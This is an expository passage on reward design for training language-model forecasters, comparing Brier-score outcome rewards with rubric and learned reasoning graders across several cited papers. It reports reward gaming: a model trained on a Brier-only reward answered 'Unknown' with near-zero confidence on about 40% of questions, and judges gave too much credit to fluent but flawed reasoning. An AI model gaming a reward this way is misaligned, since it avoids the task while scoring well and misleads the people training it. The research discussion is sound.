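If good reasoning leads to accurate forecasts, training a model on its reasoning grades should make its forecasts more accurate. The usual alternative is to reward only the outcome, which can reinforce worse reasoning. Suppose a model writes eight rationales for one question, with probabilities from 0.4 to 0.8. If the event happens, the rationale that ends in 0.8 gets the best Brier score, and training makes its reasoning more likely in future, even if a rationale that ended in 0.6 was sounder. These errors tend to cancel out, but only over a large number of questions.

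The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that rationalises that outcome. Under some training setups, outcome rewards may also encourage models to fall back on base rates. Rewarding agreement with market prices is less noisy than rewarding outcomes, but it teaches the model the market's mistakes.

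*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* argues for rubrics on similar grounds. An outcome arrives late and gives one signal for a long series of searches and inferences, so it can't show which step deserved credit. A rubric can grade each step right away. The paper points to an earlier system, Echo, that chooses forecasting rubrics by subject, but describes writing good criteria and assigning credit reliably as an open problem.

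Outcome rewards can also be improved without grading the reasoning. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model to answer open-ended questions and state its confidence. With a reward based only on the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. At such low confidence, a right answer scores hardly higher than a wrong one, so the reward did little to encourage good guesses. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4%. The combined reward gave better accuracy than the Brier reward alone, with an equally good Brier score.

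When training does reward reasoning, the quality of the grader matters. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trained a model to write plans that a second model, the executor, then carries out. Half of the reward came from the executor's result. The other half was a reasoning grade multiplied by how much the plan had helped the executor:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{exec}} + 0.5\,s_{\text{judge}}\,u_{\text{exec}}$$

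A well-written plan that didn't help would earn nothing from the second half. Even with this safeguard, using a general-purpose LLM judge with a rubric led to an average score of 51.54%, compared with 54.89% when using a grader trained to tell good reasoning from subtly damaged copies. The paper suggests that the general-purpose judge gave too much credit to fluent reasoning that missed important details.

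That judge was a small model from 2024, and the tasks were not forecasts, so a stronger judge might close the gap. But the EQM results are similar. In three of the four comparisons, a score fitted to accuracy predicted accuracy better than human ratings did. Before training a forecaster on reasoning grades, it is probably best to fit the grader to accuracy.

The EQM results also suggest a cautious way to use such a grader. Because it is much better at recognising weak reasoning than at ranking good reasoning, the reward could penalise only the worst rationales and use the Brier score to distinguish the rest. To test whether this helps, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, with and without the penalty, and compare their forecasts on new events. If the improvement were as small as Alice's lead over Carol, they might need about 260 independent events to detect it reliably.
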